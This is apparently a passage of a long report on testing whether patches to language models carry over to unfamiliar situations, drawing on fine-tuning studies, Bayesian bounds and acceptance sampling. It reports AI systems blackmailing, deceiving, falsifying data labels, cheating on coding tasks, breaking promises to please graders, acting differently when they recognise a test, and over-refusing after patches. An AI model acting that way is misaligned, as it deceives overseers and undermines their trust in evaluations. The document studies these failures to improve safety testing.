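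In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues kept the training aimed at particular failures but made the target broader. They chose ten failures and gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each. A method's score was the geometric mean of the gaps it closed, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so agents could not succeed by fixing just one. The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. It had to test the same underlying problem with different material. Six of the ten failures show the range:

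| Failure | Gap closed on the benchmarks that guided the search | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback from the user |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Deception | 82% | A new kind of incentive to deceive |
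| Prompt injection | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then applied one of the leading methods for each failure to another model, 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement on the hidden benchmark held up. This is evidence about the recipe as well as the patched model, so it bears on the invented developer's plan to reuse the 500 examples next year. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to apply.

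The last test was an audit with a tool called Petri, and it was not used to choose anything. In it, one model invents a new scenario and talks to the patched model for one, three or five turns, and a grader scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The patched models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

OpenAI researchers ran the experiment least like a fix for a particular defect. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations to teach 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another model on the usual material alone, using the same amount of computing power.

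On new conversations from the same source, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built independently, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, it improved significantly on 30 and declined significantly on three. The set included tests of scheming and deceptive tool use from earlier work by Schoen and colleagues. The model became less deceptive with tools, although the new conversations had not targeted tool use.

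Jagadeesh and colleagues then limited the 5% to conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On a general test of misalignment, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.88, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

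They acknowledge that it is hard to say how far these tests are from the training. A coding test and a medical conversation look nothing alike, but both may depend on the same tendency towards honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, because if a few broad tendencies govern many behaviours, that would explain why training on one subject helps with others. However, a developer can't rely on this to tell whether a patch works in unfamiliar situations. The patch may have changed the broad tendency or only one behaviour it governs, and the 500 examples don't show which.

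### The responses matter more than the subject

In these experiments, what the model learned to do in the training situations mattered more than the choice of situations. Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice conversations in several steps. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. The model misbehaved about 1% of the time on the three tests with this step and 19% without it, which was almost as bad as with no extra training. Leaving out a step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

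Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a similar check, using the same conversations but rewarding the model for being generally helpful and following instructions instead of showing the 15 traits. The resulting model was not significantly better than the comparison model on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original reward had produced significant gains on seven.

The result most relevant to the invented patch concerns sycophancy. Chen and colleagues repeated their search for a fix on a small model. When agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, with any examples they chose, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Without that restriction on training method, the best method closed 26.4%.

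Most of the difference came from adding a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the original model. An agent can use this penalty to train the model to answer a user who applies pressure as the copy would answer without it. With this penalty available, the best method closed 18.7% of the gap.

Supervised fine-tuning had a low figure overall, but its results varied by benchmark. The best method closed 37% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback but only about 1% on ELEPHANT, so a developer who tested only feedback would have seen a useful reduction in sycophancy. Chen and colleagues ran each version of this search once, on one model, and did not test the winning methods on the hidden benchmark. Their experiment therefore compares what the methods can achieve, but doesn't measure how well they carry over. The uneven results are still a reason for the hypothetical developer, who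 used ordinary fine-tuning, to include several kinds of sycophancy among the probe families.

### The setting in which the model learns

A fix may also depend on the setting in which it was trained, such as a chat window or a particular system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail largely because nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but not for a model acting on its own. The case from MacDiarmid and colleagues in the previous section fits this explanation, because there too the bad behaviour disappeared in chats but survived in agentic tasks.

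To test the idea, they added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to existing chat exercises. The users' requests stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools. Performance on the dilemma tests still improved slightly but significantly faster. The hypothetical developer could vary the 500 examples in the same way with little extra work.

But the advice conversations were also plain chats, and training on them carried over very well to agentic tests. So the difference in results probably comes from what the model learns from the chats.

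Zhao and colleagues, who recreated the goblin habit, looked for a way to predict, before training, how far a behaviour will spread. They used two small models and four behaviours, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. For each model and behaviour, they trained 15 versions, each under a different system prompt, for a total of 120 models. They defined a behaviour's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

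Their predictor measures how far a system prompt moves the model away from its default persona, the helpful assistant that it plays when it has no special instructions:

1. Put the system prompt in front of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. Record the model's internal activations at the end of each input, in its middle layers, and average them.
3. Do the same without the system prompt.
4. Measure the angle between the two averages, as a cosine distance.

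The further a prompt moved the model from its default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread. The average correlation across the four behaviours was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for about half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. A behaviour learned as a plain assistant therefore tends to appear everywhere, while one learned in an unusual role, such as an echo of extinct societies, tends to appear only in that role.

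Training history also affects how widely a patch spreads. When Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins without a system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts, the sycophancy spread more widely, and its narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A second patch on the same model may therefore spread differently from the first, even if the two are unrelated.

If the same holds for patches, the hypothetical developer should train without a system prompt or with a very ordinary one, then test under the prompts that move the model furthest from its default. This extrapolates from the published result, because Zhao and colleagues taught behaviours instead of removing them. They also varied only the system prompt, so their result may not apply to settings such as a long conversation or an attached document. They say that distance predicts which training prompts will lead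 to narrower behaviour, but not how far a particular behaviour will spread.

Some settings push a model towards the unwanted behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues added a prompt that told their models to give bad medical guidance. The comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.25, and the trained model's fell by 0.12. The 95% interval for the difference between the two drops is 0.05 to 0.21, so the training made the model more resistant, but the prompt still lowered its score considerably.

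A fix may also have to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from training on documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive training on other tasks. A developer who later trains the patched model on other tasks should therefore rerun the probes.

### An improvement is not a repair

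A fix can carry over in the sense that the model gets better on an unfamiliar test, and still leave most of the problem there. Chen and colleagues audited two of their winning methods in more detail, with 100 three-turn conversations for each. On the benchmarks that guided the search, the two looked about equally successful:

| Failure | Gap closed on those benchmarks | Audit score before | Audit score after | Gap closed in the audit |
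|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the audit scores, with 1 as a perfect score. The deception score after training has a margin of error of about 0.6, so the contrast is far too large to be due to chance. No one could have predicted from the benchmarks which of the two fixes would carry over to the audit.

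Raising the benchmark score further did not reduce deception. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, slightly better than the top-ranked method, though within the margin of error. A method near the bottom, which had improved the benchmarks a little, scored 8.1, significantly worse than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the levelling off, including limits on what models can learn from these benchmarks and on what such small models can learn at all.

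Some apparent carry-over may also come from the model refusing more often. In the experiments with a single jailbreak benchmark, the researchers disqualified methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the disqualified methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the remaining methods. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found a milder version of this. Their trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals do not explain most of the gain.

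However, the gain was smaller on realistic inputs. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic, partly to reduce the chance that the model would recognize a test. The model improved on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. The overall average was 9.1, so the other 37 evaluations must have averaged a gain of about 11.5. Developers who rely on artificial tests may therefore overestimate how much a fix will carry over to real use.

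Checks for side effects also need enough test prompts. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions. They describe this check as ruling out a collapse, not as proof that the model's abilities are unchanged. All ten reported methods passed, but all ten models scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test had only 200 prompts, too few to confirm a drop of that size in any one model. However, if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

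### Why there is no reliable base rate

The share of narrow patches that carry over is not known, so the invented developer can't start from that figure. The closest thing to a count comes from the main experiment on ten failures, which had ten successes out of ten on the hidden benchmarks. Even if these were independent draws from all the patches that developers make, up to 26% of patches could still fail to carry over, by the same formula as for a clean run of probes.

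The ten fixes are not independent draws, because the same agents found them all with the same procedure. Each was the best of dozens or hundreds of attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The researchers caught 26 such cases among 1,601 methods and excluded them. A developer who writes one set of 500 examples has not done a comparable search.

The figure would also depend on which experiments we counted. Each of the four fixes guided by a single benchmark failed to improve at least one other benchmark for the same problem. Counting them with the ten successes gives a success rate of ten out of 14, or 71%. If the researchers had run 20 more teams with one benchmark each, the rate would probably have been much lower, even though patches in general would be no different.

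Published results are also biased toward techniques that generalized. Kutasov and colleagues say they chose their case study to highlight techniques that had proved surprisingly effective, largely because they generalized well, so the published successes are a poor sample of everything the company tried. Developers have little reason to write up a routine patch that worked only on its own test set.

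Running many evaluations does not solve this, because a single training run can raise or lower many scores together. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.11 between alignment evaluations across OpenAI's models. If improvements are equally correlated, the design effect for 53 evaluations is about 6.6, so they provide about as much information as eight independent ones. Eight is a rough estimate, but it is more realistic than 53. The published error bars also leave out variation between training runs.

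The studies give a range of possible outcomes. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the 20 families cover 90% of real false corrections and that the old failure rate in the other 10% was 8%. The first attempt to train away blackmail removed only about a third of the misbehaviour, even on tests that closely copied its training data. If the patch does no better than that in the uncovered situations, the overall bound is about 0.8%. Training on the advice conversations removed about 95% of the misbehaviour on tests that looked quite different from them. If the patch does that well, the bound is 0.31%, almost the same as if the families had covered everything.

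## How do prior knowledge and the cost of a mistake change the number?

A developer can use what they know about earlier fixes in the calculation as a prior, which here is a probability distribution over possible failure rates. They then consider how harmful a mistake would be when deciding how sure they need to be.

### Updating a belief about the failure rate

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each failure rate by the chance of the observed results at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For pass-or-fail results, the usual prior is a beta distribution, the same flexible curve that described the probe families. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). After n probes with k failures, the updated distribution is:

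Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Longjohn and colleagues use this update to make their estimates for each prompt. The parameters work like counts of failures and passes that the developer has already seen.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 1,000 clean probes it becomes Beta(1, 1001), which has an average of about 0.1% and gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.30%. The ordinary 95% bound is also about 0.30%, so reading it as a 95% probability, which is generally a mistake, gives the right answer for a reader who started from a uniform prior.

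With the same prior, the chance that the next m probes are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean probes, that chance is 50% for the next 1,000, 9% for the next 10,000 and 0.1% for the next million. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. If we knew nothing about a program beforehand and it has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for as long again without failing.

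### When the prior carries the argument

A more favourable prior reduces the number of probes needed. A developer who starts from Beta(1, 500), which has an average failure rate of 0.2%, needs only about 500 clean probes to reach the 0.30% bound. A developer who starts from Beta(1, 1,000) already meets that bound before running any probes.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what prior belief would lead someone to conclude, after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, that a program had an even chance of running for a million more. One such prior already gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises that to 50%. The arithmetic is almost the same for a developer who runs 1,000 clean probes and hopes for a million clean conversations. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, so the developer needs separate evidence for it.

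That evidence could be the developer's record with earlier patches. If the developer started from a uniform prior and all n earlier patches worked, the chance that the next one works is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance is 92%. This estimate assumes that the new patch resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

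### The same problem in software

Aircraft software may have to meet a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated that a tester running one copy of a program that just met this limit would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years. Language models are easier to test because they can answer many probes in parallel, but a person or a program still has to grade every reply.

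Engineers had hoped to save time by tracking how quickly a program improved as they removed its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft limit. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. Edward Adams's study of large IBM systems found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) points out that removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten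 times as many. Patching 20 rare ways in which a model gives in to false corrections may therefore improve it less than patching one common way.

### How often do fixes go wrong?

These growth models usually assume that every fix works. Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several processes, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

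*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes of incomplete fixes: developers were misled by how the crash looked, overlooked similar modules, or introduced a new error. A patch to a language model can fail in comparable ways, by covering only one form of pushback or by teaching the model to reject true corrections. But the rate of incomplete fixes in ordinary software is only a rough guide, because nobody can read the changes that 500 training examples make to a model's weights the way a programmer can read a code change.

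How much a clean test lowers the probability of a bad patch depends on the failure rate a bad patch would leave. Suppose the developer starts with a prior probability of 20% that the patch is bad, and a good patch would leave a failure rate of 0.1%. If a bad patch would leave a rate of 1%, 1,000 clean probes lower that probability to about one in 34,000. If a bad patch would leave a rate of 0.2%, the same result lowers it only to 8%.

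### How much evidence from before the patch still counts?

The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past operation only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. Small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically, so the old record should still count as evidence. They suggest limiting confidence in a fix according to how often similar fixes have made a system worse.

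The unpatched model failed 8% of the time on the behaviour that the invented patch targets, so its record there gives little reason for trust. The record is more useful for side effects. Suppose it gives 99% confidence that the unpatched model wrongly rejected no more than 0.1% of true corrections, and the developer is 90% confident that the patch has not raised this rate. How much testing does the patched model need?

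*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to answer this type of question. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as the two above, instead of a complete prior. The calculation then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. That prior puts the good cases exactly at the 0.1% limit and the bad ones at a rate just low enough to have a fair chance of passing the test.

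The table shows the worst-case average failure rate. The first row comes from the paper, and the other two use the same formula:

| Confidence that the patch did no harm | Before testing | After 10 clean probes | After 1,000 clean probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| 75% | 26% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 51% | 2.8% | 0.13% |

Without testing, the result depends almost entirely on the developer's confidence in the patch, but after 1,000 clean probes that confidence hardly matters. A developer who doesn't know how often patches cause harm can therefore assume 50%, which Littlewood and colleagues suggest as a cautious figure for bug fixes, with very little effect on the result.

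More probes will not bring the worst case below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out a rate of exactly 0.1%. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unreasonably pessimistic. They suggest that the assessor also state how likely it is that the old system was much better than the limit. If the assessor sees a 50% chance that the old system never fails and has 90% confidence in the change, 10,000 clean tests lower the worst case to 0.0037%.

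They also warn against using beliefs about an old system as the prior for a new one, which can seem cautious to someone who is certain that the new system is at least as good. In one of their examples, this prior gives an average failure rate of about 0.0009% after 100,000 clean tests, but the worst case is 0.0026%, about three times as high. The worst case is higher because the change may have turned a very bad system, which the tests would quickly have exposed, into a mediocre one that is more likely to pass them.

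### From costs to a number of probes

Kaur derives the amount of evidence needed for a release from two judgments. One is the prior odds, O, that the model is bad rather than good. The other is the cost ratio, L, which is the cost of releasing a bad model divided by the cost of delaying a good one. Releasing is the better choice once the odds of a bad model have fallen to 1/L, so the test has to multiply the prior odds by a factor no larger than:

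τ = 1/(L × O)

If releasing a bad model is 100 times as harmful as a delay, and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The test must then reduce the odds that the model is bad by a factor of 100.

As in Wald's test, each clean probe multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two models' pass rates. Kaur compares a bad model that fails at rate p with a good one that fails half as often, which gives:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)], or roughly 2 × ln(1/τ)/p

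At even odds and a cost ratio of 100, the developer needs 915 clean probes if the bad rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The invented test of 1,000 probes is therefore long enough only if the bad rate is about 0.9% or more. These numbers are high partly because the two models are so similar, with the good one failing half as often as the bad one. If it failed a tenth as often, the developer would need about 5,100 clean probes at a bad rate of 0.1%.

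The next table keeps the bad rate at 0.1% and the good rate at 0.05%, but changes the two judgments:

| Prior odds of a bad model | Cost ratio | Clean probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1,000 | 13,806 |
| Even | 100 | 9,204 |
| 1 to 4 | 100 | 6,433 |
| 1 to 99 | 100 | 21 |

If a mistake is ten times as costly, the number of probes needed rises by only half, because the number depends on the logarithm of the cost. If the failure is ten times rarer, the number rises tenfold. Developers therefore need to decide which failure rate would be unacceptable, but a rough cost ratio is enough.

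The conclusion in the last row also rests mainly on the prior. A developer who is already 99% sure that the patch is good needs only 21 probes, which could hardly detect anything at these rates.

Under this rule, a run with one failure can still count in the patch's favour. Models with failure rates of 1% and 0.5% should both fail more than once in 1,000 probes, so a single failure would still favour the 0.5% rate by about 77 to 1, compared with 154 to 1 for no failures.

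### The claims ladder

Kaur arranges the claims that a clean test can support in a "claims ladder". The numbers are the independent clean probes needed for each claim. "Shift" means a change in the odds between a model that fails at the stated rate and one that fails half as often:

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the failure rate | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
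| A twofold shift towards the good model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A bad model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| A tenfold shift | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A hundredfold shift | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If its probes were independent, the invented test would support every claim in the 1% column. It would support only the upper bound in the 0.1% column, because 1,000 clean probes shift the odds there by a factor of 1.6. Readers can't tell which column applies from a report of "no failures in 1,000 probes" alone.

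Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 items, to be completed separately for each kind of harm. These are the main ones, filled in for the invented patch with even prior odds and a cost ratio of 10:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and setting | Giving way to false corrections in ordinary use |
| Procedure and unit of trial | Fixed probes, each counted as one trial |
| Failures, trials and replies per probe | 0, 1,000 and 1 |
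| Correlation within families | Assumed to be 0.1 |
| Upper bound, ignoring and allowing for families | 0.30% and 0.86% |
| Evidence threshold (τ) | 0.1 |
| Result on a model known to be bad | The unpatched model failed 80 of 1,000 |
| Shift in the odds | 154-fold at 1%, 1.6-fold at 0.1% (if independent) |
| Match with real use | Families cover an assumed 90% |
| Results on unfamiliar kinds of probe | Not tested |

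The template also asks developers to set the smallest difference they want to detect before they run the test. For very rare harms, they should state whether a test of feasible size with no failures could support the claim and, if not, what other evidence they are relying on.

### A verbal habit and a dangerous disclosure

If a patch meant to stop a model from mentioning goblins fails, some users are mildly annoyed, and the developer can count the remaining mentions in live traffic and try again. Suppose a failed patch is twice as bad as a delay, and the developer would mind if 1% of replies still mentioned a goblin. If the patch is as likely to work as not before testing, 138 clean probes are enough.

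For a patch that stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen more contagious, a developer might consider a failure 10,000 times as bad as a delay and a failure rate of one in 100,000 unacceptable. The same formula then gives about 1.84 million clean probes. The higher ratio multiplies the number of probes by only 13, while the lower failure rate multiplies it by 1,000.

The average rate is also less informative for the dangerous patch. Someone who wants the information can keep asking, and a model that reveals it once in 1,000 attempts on average will probably reveal it within 1,000 attempts. Anyone who finds a prompt that works can also share it.

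Kaur treats 100,000 independent probes as a practical ceiling. With that limit, a test cannot shift the odds even twofold when the failure rate is below about one in 70,000. Kaur does not claim that chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms are this rare, because their rates are largely unmeasured. If the harms are this rare, developers should stop enlarging the test and rely on other kinds of evidence.

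Developers can also design the system so that the patch doesn't have to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed an assumed failure rate below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A developer could add a filter that checks the patched model's replies. If the patch and the filter each missed one dangerous request in 100, and their failures were independent, only one in 10,000 would get past both. But Littlewood and Strigini note that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the developer would have to test the patch and the filter together.

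## Where does the comparison with factory inspection break down?

Dodge and Romig developed their acceptance plans for telephone parts, and the US Army used such plans for shells. A patched model differs from these products in several ways. Some of these differences barely affect an acceptance plan, but others can make its result almost worthless even when the arithmetic is correct.

### One model instead of many items

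In a lot of 5,000 bolts, each bolt is good or defective before the inspector arrives, but the inspector doesn't know how many are defective. The patched model is a single object, and its replies don't exist until someone asks for them. The developer doesn't know the failure rate p, which is the chance that the next reply fails.

This difference matters because of a theorem Alexander Mood published in 1943. Suppose a factory process is stable, so each item independently has the same known chance of being defective. Then the number of defects in a sample gives no information about the number in the rest of the lot.

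Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory... A Response*, sets out the proof. The total number of defects in the lot follows the binomial formula behind the OC curve. Given that total, the number in a random sample follows the hypergeometric formula, which allows for drawing without replacement. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives the chance of d defects among the N − n items that nobody inspected:

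P(d) = C(N − n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(N − n − d)

This formula does not include the number of defects in the sample. If 1% of a factory's bolts are defective and the inspector checks 200 out of 5,000, the other 4,800 will contain 48 defective bolts on average, whether the sample contained none or six. The AQL plan would reject about 2% of such lots, although their uninspected bolts would be no worse than those in the accepted lots.

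Barnett corrected an article that had concluded that a sample is therefore useless for judging a lot. The sample is part of the lot, so finding six defects in it raises the expected total from 50 to 54. But checking 200 of the 5,000 bolts reduces the variance of that estimate by only 4%.

Sampling is much more useful when lots vary in quality. Suppose half the lots are 0.5% defective and the other half 4.6%. The same plan accepts nearly all the good lots and a tenth of the bad ones, so the average defect rate falls from 2.6% in submitted lots to 0.9% in accepted lots.

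A patched model with fixed weights and settings is a stable process in Mood's sense, so if the developer already knew its failure rate p, the probes would give no information about later conversations. They are useful because p is unknown and varies between patches, as quality varies between lots. An acceptance plan therefore still works for a model, but it judges the process rather than a batch. An inspector can check all 5,000 bolts, but a developer can't check every response because the model can always receive another request.

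### Requests have no complete list

To sample a lot at random, an inspector must be able to pick any item in it. Statisticians call the complete list of items a frame. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) distinguishes enumerative studies, which guide action on the material in the frame, from analytic studies, which guide action on the process that produced it. Deciding what to pay for a shipload of ore is an enumerative problem, and choosing between two drugs for future patients is an analytic one. Examining everything in the frame would fully answer the question about the ore, but not the one about the drugs.

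Suppose the developer has a log of last month's false corrections and draws 1,000 of them at random as probes. If the patch passes every probe, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate across the log is below 0.30%. But the decision to release the patch concerns future requests, which nobody can list. Deming calls this kind of decision an analytic problem, and argues that nobody can calculate the risk of getting it wrong because nobody has data on future conditions. The 5% consumer's risk in an acceptance plan therefore holds only if future requests resemble the probes.

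An airline once wrote to Deming that its new aircraft would be tested for 1,250 hours "under all conditions" before entering service. After that, he resolved to make experts specify the range of stresses in advance and explain that the results held only within that range. A developer could do the same by listing the languages, conversation lengths, system prompts and file types in the test.

Beyond that range, people have to rely on their knowledge of the subject. Deming describes a railway where two years of tests found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore per car. The engineers could use this result because they were confident the next year would be similar, which they could not have learned from statistical theory.

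For analytic studies, Deming also suggests choosing test conditions that differ widely instead of a representative sample. Someone comparing two varieties of wheat might begin with places that have very different climates and rainfall. The invented developer could start with the longest conversations, the most insistent users and the strangest system prompts. Such a sample can't measure the average failure rate, but it may show where the patch stops working.

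### No series of comparable lots

The switching rules protect a buyer by tightening inspection after bad lots, so they only work if a supplier keeps sending similar lots. Patches don't form such a series, because each one may target a different behaviour or model.

After release, however, the developer can treat each week's conversations as a lot. For example, it could grade 1,000 randomly chosen false corrections a week and investigate if five or more fail. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this would cause a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate rose to 1%, the check would have a 97% chance of detecting the rise in the first week. Because the weights are fixed, an alarm would point to a change in the requests, the grader or the software around the model.

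This kind of monitoring finds failures only after users have run into them. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming writes that the most expensive tests are the ones customers carry out themselves.

### Retraining changes more than the defect

When a lot fails inspection, the customer can return it to the supplier. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes another option for office records, which is to inspect every record and redo the bad ones. Correcting one record or throwing away one bolt doesn't change the others. But a developer can't remove individual bad replies from a model, because retraining changes the weights that produce all its other replies.

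Needless refusals are a common side effect of behavioural patches, and some of the jailbreak fixes that Chen and colleagues disqualified caused them. Small datasets can also have very broad effects. The Longterm Wiki summarizes research in which training on 6,000 examples of insecure code produced misaligned behaviour about 20% of the time in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1. Those examples taught bad behaviour, so they show how far the effects of narrow training can spread, but not how often a well-meant patch does harm.

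A developer therefore needs a separate acceptance plan for each important behaviour, and has to rerun all of them after every retraining. Using several plans makes a good patch less likely to pass. With ten independent plans that each have a 5% producer's risk, a patch that is good in every respect has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Cutting the producer's risk to 0.5% per plan lowers that chance to about 5%, but with the limits of 0.1% and 1% used earlier, each plan then needs 913 probes instead of 628.

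### Products do not notice inspection

A bolt is equally strong whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model can often detect a test and may behave differently in one. In September 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, reported in *A Science of Scheming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

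Apollo had similar doubts about Google's Gemini 4 Argon a month later. Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but more often mentioned being tested, and it once greeted the evaluators reading its reasoning. In February 2026, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduces it. In an experiment that the Longterm Wiki describes, researchers altered a model's internal activations so that it mentioned being tested in 0% to 40% of cases instead of about 80%. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1% and 9%.

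On the other side, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding sentences about being tested to an open-weight model's reasoning, or deleting them, had little effect on its behaviour (cited in Jonnalagadda, 2026). *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often correctly identified an alignment test and still chose the misaligned action. The model seemed to be reasoning mainly about what the grader would reward, rather than about whether the scenario was real.

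*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, directly measured this tendency, called reward-seeking, in which a model forms a view of what its grader rewards and acts on it. In one example, a model had to give a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

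A model may distrust claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs through training:

1. They wrote synthetic articles, papers and textbooks implying that graders reward one style of code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
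3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The difference between the two rates is the grader gap. If the model ignores graders, changing its beliefs about them should have little effect, but a reward-seeker will follow the grader in both copies. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

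They then tested several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The grader gap grew as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. They also tested honesty, using tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or completing the task, a belief that had made little difference early on. The run had no safety training, so these results don't show how honest the released o3 was.

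A model that behaves well only because it believes a grader rewards good behaviour will also pass alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a good score then does not distinguish aligned models from models that will behave badly elsewhere. They add that training against misbehaviour may change only what such a model believes about rewards.

For the invented patch, suppose the model passes every probe that it recognises as a test, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other probes are then evidence about its behaviour with users:

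| Share of the 1,000 probes recognised | Informative probes | Upper bound on the failure rate when the model does not suspect a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.60% |
| 90% | 100 | 3.0% |
| 98.9% | 11 | 24% |
| All | 0 | None |

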